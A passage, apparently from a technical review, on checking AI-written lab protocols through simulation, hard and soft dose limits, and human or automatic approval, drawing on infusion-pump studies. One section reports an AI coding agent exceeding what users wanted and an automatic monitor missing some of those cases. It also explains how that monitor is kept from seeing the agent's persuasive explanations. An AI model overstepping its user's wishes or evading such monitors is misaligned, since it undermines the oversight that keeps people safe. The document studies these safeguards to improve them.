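Eight random candidates would include one of the top four only about 4 percent of the time, but the last two rows cast doubt on the proposal's exact rank. Both have a stimulation strength of zero, so their scores should be identical whichever region is targeted. They differ by 0.018, more than twice the gap of 0.0082 between the proposal and the best candidate. Liu describes the simulator as deterministic, so something uncontrolled, perhaps the starting state, must have varied between runs. The proposal still beat both unstimulated runs by a wider margin, but the simulation cannot reliably separate fourth place from first or from somewhat lower.

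The estimated benefit also depended on the software. The proposal improved the worst patient's score over no stimulation by 1.7 percent in the original search and by 10.8 percent in a newer software environment.

Most of the apparent benefit disappeared when Liu tested the proposal on a larger group of 20 virtual patients, who differed more from one another, including in where their seizures began. The average score was −0.4501 without stimulation and −0.4518 with it, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.90). Eleven patients improved and nine got worse.

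A responder rate of 55 percent is weak evidence that stimulation worked. If it did nothing and each patient had an even chance of improving, 11 or more out of 20 would still improve about 41 percent of the time. The two patients with temporal lobe seizures improved the most, but two are too few to support a conclusion. A useful control would be to run each patient several times without stimulation. If about half of them improved between identical runs, the responder rate would be little evidence that stimulation helps.

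### A safe protocol and a useful one

Liu's simulation cannot show whether the proposal is safe. The stimulation strength is a number added to an equation, not a current in microamps, and the model has no pulse duration, frequency or electrode. Without these, nobody can calculate the charge per phase. A laboratory would have to choose all of them before it could apply the limits in the earlier examples.

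Conversely, a device could stimulate the hippocampus within every charge limit and leave the average patient no better off.

Combining safety and benefit in a single score would be risky because a large predicted benefit could outweigh an unsafe dose. Liu's score ignores dose, so the top-scoring candidate in the grid uses five times the strength of the proposal for a gain smaller than the unexplained variation. In a loop like Hill's, safety limits should determine which protocols may run, and the score should rank only those.

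The score can also reward the wrong outcome. A simulated brain with no activity would not fluctuate, so it would get a perfect score of zero. Liu acknowledges that the score is not an established stand-in for the frequency or severity of seizures. The worst patient's score improved by 39.8 percent when the language model could directly change the simulated brain's excitability, but no stimulator has a setting for excitability.

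### What each simulation can certify

Suppose a robot adds caged dopamine to cultures in a plate and carries it to a microscope, whose stage moves each culture under an ultraviolet light. Each of the systems could catch a different mistake, under certain conditions:

| Mistake | What could catch it | Condition |
|--|--|--|
| The arm inserts the plate while the microscope's door is closed | PRISM's twin | someone has modelled the microscope and its door |
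| The stage moves by a distance instead of to a position, and the light misses the culture | EnvTrace's comparison | a correct reference script exists |
| The script reuses a tip between the dopamine and a control well | AEGIS's script check | a rule covers it, or the model recognises the problem |
| The pipette releases half the dopamine | AEGIS's camera | the liquid is visible in the tip |
| The stock solution is ten times too concentrated | none of them | someone measures the concentration |
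| The dose is right but the neurons do not respond | a model of the neurons | someone has tested the model on living cultures |

The CL1 simulator would not help with the last mistake, because its neurons do not respond to stimulation by default.

How far a pass can be trusted also depends on how closely the simulation matches the equipment. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model-written programs for physical equipment, reports that researchers rarely measure whether a simulated pass carries over to reality. Hsu and colleagues ran a PCR protocol on the real bench, but one successful protocol is little evidence of how often the twin is wrong. The EnvTrace scores compare one simulated run with another, and Liu's patients are all virtual, so neither tests whether a pass carries over.

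A laboratory can measure part of this gap before it uses living tissue by running harmless protocols on both the twin and the equipment, with coloured water in place of dopamine and a resistor in place of an organoid, and comparing the measured volumes and currents with the predictions. If the measurements matched the predictions for all of 50 varied protocols, the true rate of disagreement for similar protocols could still be as high as about 6 percent. The cells' response has no such substitute, so a model of it needs testing on cultures, starting with doses the laboratory already knows they tolerate.

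## Human approval of protocols and of limit overrides

A dry run can show what a protocol will do, but someone still has to decide whether to run it. Most measurements of how well people make such decisions come from hospitals and from programmers who work with AI agents. Laboratories have described human approval more often than they have measured how well it works.

### Testing a script piece by piece

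*Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez, 2025) describes a routine called STEP (segment, test, evaluate, proceed) for researchers who have ChatGPT write their instrument code. The user tells the model to begin with very simple code and to "stop at every step for me to confirm it works". The user then runs each piece on the equipment and reports the result before the model writes the next one.

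They used the routine to build a scanner from a motorised stage, a light detector and an instrument that measures the detector's current. The stage moves a sample under an optical fibre and stops at each point for a measurement. The finished program produced a recognisable image of a pattern cut from aluminium foil. With small changes to the hardware, the same code mapped a photodetector's response in 200 by 120 steps.

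Xie and colleagues did not count the model's errors, time the work or compare STEP with asking for the whole program at once. Their scanner shows that STEP can lead to working code, but not how many mistakes it catches. The final check was also unusually easy because they could compare the image with a photograph of the foil, whereas experimenters who stimulate neurons rarely know in advance what the correct result looks like.

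Xie and colleagues also built an agent that needs no confirmation between steps. It writes code, runs it on the instrument, reads the output or error message and tries again until the task is complete. It measured how the current through a light-sensitive resistor changes with voltage. They still recommend testing generated code in a sandbox under human supervision.

Because each test on living tissue adds to the dose, a laboratory could keep the routine but connect the tissue last:

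1. Connect to the stimulator and read its serial number.
2. Upload the settings with the output switched off, and read them back.
3. Send one pulse through a resistor and measure the current.
4. Send the whole train through the resistor and count the pulses.
5. Run the complete script with simulated spikes, including long silences and sudden bursts.
6. Connect the culture and start at a low current.

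Step 4 would expose a stimulation train that never ends. If the model edits the script after step 6, the user should return to step 3, because a correction can break something that worked before.

### Soft and hard limits on hospital pumps

Hospitals have much better records of what people do when software flags a dose. A "smart" infusion pump checks the dose a nurse enters against a library of limits for each drug. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Infusion Pumps* (2020), a nurse can override a soft limit without changing the settings, but a hard limit blocks the infusion until someone reprograms the pump. Nurses can also bypass the library by running the pump in a basic mode.

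*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The patients were human and people entered the doses, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a researcher would approve a language model's mistake. They do show how people respond to the two kinds of limit.

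| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions with the library | Override rate | Share of all changes after an alert |
|--|--|--|--|
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change of rate in one step | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | no override possible | 68.0% |

Hard limits caused the fewest alerts but most of the changes. Their share of changes is high partly because Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, count every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a change. Their data cannot show which overrides were mistakes. Many were probably correct, since nurses often have to raise a dose as a patient's condition changes.

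Soft limits did better in a neonatal intensive care unit. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts. Nurses overrode 79 percent of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such an alert. Hard maximums stopped 160 attempts to exceed them, some at up to 29 times the permitted dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been trying to fill the tubing faster.

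Many alerts can also come from a single case. One baby accounted for 75 percent of the unit's alerts in one month, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. A nurse who has dismissed hundreds of alerts for the same drug has little reason to read the next one closely.

Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues (2020), in *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, reviewed 46 studies and concluded that the benefit of smart pumps remains unclear. In studies without a control group, 4.8 to 14 percent of soft alerts led someone to avert an error. The review attributes most interceptions to hard limits and recommends using more of them.

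Neither kind of limit catches a wrong dose within the permitted range. The study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. The surveyors estimated that smart pumps without a link to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these errors. The other 50 are comparable to stimulation settings that are wrong but within the limits.

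### What carries over to laboratory perfusion

A laboratory that pumps drugs or nutrients over tissue can use more hard limits than a hospital, because a patient may need an unusual dose within minutes, while a culture can usually wait until someone has checked the request. But researchers often test doses that nobody has tried, so limits copied from old protocols would block legitimate experiments.

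People bypass limits that interrupt their work too often. Nurses in the neonatal unit used the basic mode for 13 percent of infusion starts. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 34 percent during a Colombian hospital's first year with the system. The hard limits there blocked some extreme entries, including noradrenaline at 350 times the maximum, but they did not apply to infusions outside the library. The laboratory equivalent is running the pump from its front panel or calling the manufacturer's software directly.

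Better limits can reduce the temptation to work around them. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes an effort to increase use of the dose-checking software at a children's hospital. Updating the drug library produced the largest increase in use and the largest drop in alerts. A perfusion laboratory should also have a separate setting for filling its tubes, with the culture disconnected, so that users don't have to enter a false flow rate to save time.

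Another neonatal study, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested limits before using them. The researchers read reports of past errors and then programmed pumps with 2, 5 and 10 times the intended rate. A laboratory could do the same on paper. If the normal flow is 15 microlitres a minute, the soft limit 25 and the hard limit 60, the hard limit blocks a fivefold error (75) and a tenfold error (150). A twofold error (30) triggers only a warning, so the protection depends on a person who may be used to dismissing warnings.

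The 97.8 percent override rate for sudden changes suggests that any limit on how much a loop like Hill's may raise the current between runs should be hard. If it were soft, the experimenter might confirm every jump.

Narváez-Martínez and colleagues list an accidental change of concentration among the errors that smart pumps cannot detect. Simulations of liquid handling cannot detect it either. A second person could check the label and the dilution.

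If a laboratory allows overrides, the agent that wrote the protocol should not be able to confirm one. The person who confirms it should give a reason, and the override should expire after that run. The human-issued tokens in the ion laboratory, by contrast, can cover repeated runs for days.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 percent. Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, so the company also ran an experiment.

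The study's participants were 1,053 hired professional testers who knew it was about coding but were not told which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker based on a language model blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

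Adding the testers' decisions to the checker's would have made almost no difference. The testers refused only six commands that the checker allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results to justify switching its customers from manual approval to the automatic checker. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a neuroscientist with a culture that took months to grow might read more carefully. But the dangerous commands in the test were meant to be obvious, and a wrong current may be harder to notice, since 2.0 and 20 µA differ only by a decimal point.

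The experiment doesn't show that an automatic checker would do as well on stimulation protocols. An earlier version of the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says the checker should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

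Frequent prompts would be a particular problem in an organoid laboratory. One block of Hill's game lasts at most about 20 seconds. If a person had to approve every block of an experiment that might run all day, the 50th prompt would arrive in less than 17 minutes. The reviewer would probably look for a way to stop the prompts, as many programmers do. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

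Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, and a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, a plan gives the reader something to think about, and it needs one approval instead of a hundred.

### The dispute over AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, raises the question of what a person should approve. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that run them. Its developers described it in *Nature* in 2026, and Turner (2026) collects the main reactions in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*.

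The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature*'s news reporter that a user sets up the operation and is then "not in the loop". Lucks considers it very important to have a person there. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. The two seem to agree that people should authorise experiments, but they differ more over whether the system as described has enough oversight.

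In a commentary published with the paper, James Zou separates operational safety from biosecurity and calls for screening experiments before they run. AutoDNA already simulates its instrument code, which can catch a command to measure a sample that isn't in the machine yet, but this kind of simulation cannot detect whether the experiment would make something dangerous. A person who approved every instrument command might miss the danger too, because each command could look routine.

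AutoDNA also shows that "a human in the loop" can mean several different people. Turner points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The person who requests an experiment may have none of this expertise. If that person also approves it, the experiment gets little expert review.

### What a reviewer can catch

The best reason to have a person approve protocols is that none of the automatic checks tests whether an experiment is worth doing. A protocol can pass all of them and still compare two conditions that differ in three ways. Someone who knows the purpose of the experiment can notice this before the protocol uses up a culture.

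Outside reviewers have found problems of this kind in automated research, though sometimes late. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots and AI to make new materials. According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), its developers had to correct a 2023 paper about dozens of new materials after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Those questions would have remained even if the robots had carried out every step correctly.

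Hospital data also suggest that review works better before staff reach the pump. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes an Australian study in which pharmacists had to annotate patients' medication charts. Administration errors fell from 16.6 to 8.1 percent, and then to 3.9 percent after the hospital introduced smart pumps. Other changes over the same years may have contributed, but it makes sense to have an expert review the plan and the pump enforce numerical limits.

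A reviewer is unlikely to catch faults that appear only during the run, so approval in advance cannot replace measurements during the experiment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of biological experiments. Genentech's foaming samples are another example of such faults.

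The model's explanation of a protocol can make review worse, because language models write fluent reasons for wrong settings as easily as for right ones. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its automatic checker so that a persuasive one cannot lead it to a bad decision. The checker receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions, and it performed worse in tests when it also received Claude's messages and the results of earlier actions. Human reviewers may respond differently, but a laboratory could show them the protocol before the explanation.

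### A review screen for one pulse protocol

Small hospital simulations in the review by Kuitunen and colleagues suggest that the screen should do the arithmetic for the reviewer, not just lay out the settings more clearly. A calculator that converted medication orders into volumes and rates raised the recognition of unsafe doses from 19 to 93 percent. Clearer printed orders let nurses check pump settings faster but did not help them find programming errors. A step-by-step checklist raised overall error detection from 38 to 55 percent, but it also brought no significant gain for pump programming.

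Take the earlier request for 40 pulses of 10 µA, one every 20 milliseconds, with phases of 200 µs and no electrode named. The model returned a frequency of 20 Hz and chose electrode 3. Suppose the last approved run used 5 µA on electrode 5, with a pulse every 20 milliseconds, and the laboratory allows 4 nC per phase and 10,000 pulses a day on each electrode. The screen could show:

| Item | Content for this file |
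|--|--|
| Request beside result | "one every 20 milliseconds" next to one every 50 milliseconds; electrode 3 next to a blank |
| Plotted waveform | one pulse in close-up, and the whole train, which lasts 2 seconds |
| Charge | 2 nC per phase; 80 nC in each direction over the train; no net charge |
| Changes since the last approved run | current from 5 to 10 µA; interval from 20 to 50 milliseconds; electrode from 5 to 3 |
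| Limits nearly reached | 9,440 of 10,000 daily pulses on electrode 3, including this run |

The first row shows both of the model's errors. The model can produce this row by copying the words in the request that support each value, and software can confirm that the request contains those words. No words in the request support the choice of electrode, so its space stays blank. The interval comes from the dry run, so the reviewer doesn't have to convert hertz to milliseconds.

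Software should also draw the waveform from the dry run, since a plot made by the model might not match the protocol it wrote. Two plots are needed, one of the full train and one enlarged to show a single pulse, because a 0.4-millisecond pulse takes up less than half a pixel when a 2-second train fills a screen 2,000 pixels wide. The vertical axis should have a fixed scale with the current limit marked on it, because pulses of 2 and 20 µA look identical on an axis that scales to the data.

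A reviewer can use the list of changes to spot a pointless experiment. If the aim is to find out whether doubling the current produces more spikes, this run cannot show that, because the interval and the electrode have changed too. To notice this, the reviewer also needs to see the aim on the screen, preferably in the experimenter's own words.

The last row should stay short. If it listed every setting above half its limit, reviewers would soon skip it, as nurses skip most soft alerts. Here it has one entry, which might prompt the reviewer to ask why electrode 3 has already delivered 9,400 pulses today.

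For a control script, the approval screen needs to show a range instead of a single total. For Hill's game, it could show a maximum of 200 reward pulses per electrode, or 200 nC in each direction, and an average of about 76 pulses per block if the predator moved at random. Once a reviewer has approved the script and its maximum, the blocks could run without further prompts until one of these figures changes or the culture shows signs of harm.

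Reviewers also need uninterrupted time. In one of the simulations, nurses interrupted while verifying the volumes on portable pumps made errors 94 percent of the time. A separate booth, a standard procedure and reading aloud reduced this to 58 percent, which is still poor for a final safeguard.

A laboratory can test its reviewers by planting faulty protocols among the real ones, with the approval button disconnected from the equipment for the planted ones. The faults should include a wrong unit, an electrode that does not exist and a comparison that cannot work, and reviewers should see some of them at the end of a long day. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted faults could still be missing up to about 14 percent of similar ones.
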